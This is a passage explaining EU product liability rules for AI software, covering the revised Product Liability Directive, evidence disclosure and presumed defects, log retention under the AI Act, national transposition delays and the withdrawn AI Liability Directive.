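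The new Product Liability Directive concerns the maker of the alert system. It covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that claimants must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Only natural persons can claim, so a patient whose tumour went undetected could claim but a bank that lost money could not.

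Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence it holds, which could include the error rates an investigator needs for the third step of the procedure. Cutajar (2026) adds in *Defective By Design* that if the defendant refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The defendant can try to rebut that presumption. Claimants have three years to sue from when they learn of the damage, but the AI Act requires logs to be kept for a minimum of only six months, so a hospital's logs could be deleted well before a patient sues.

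Member states have been slow to write the Directive into national law. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that in June 2026 only Hungary had done so, and ten others had published drafts. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, though its government said it would meet the deadline. Britain is considering a similar reform, and its Law Commission is consulting until January 2027.

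These measures do not determine when an operator is at fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in the ordinary liability rules, but withdrew the draft in the second half of 2025. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) explains that liability outside the harmonised rules is still governed by each country's own law. An operator who dismisses the same alert on the same evidence could therefore face different legal tests in Ireland and Hungary.
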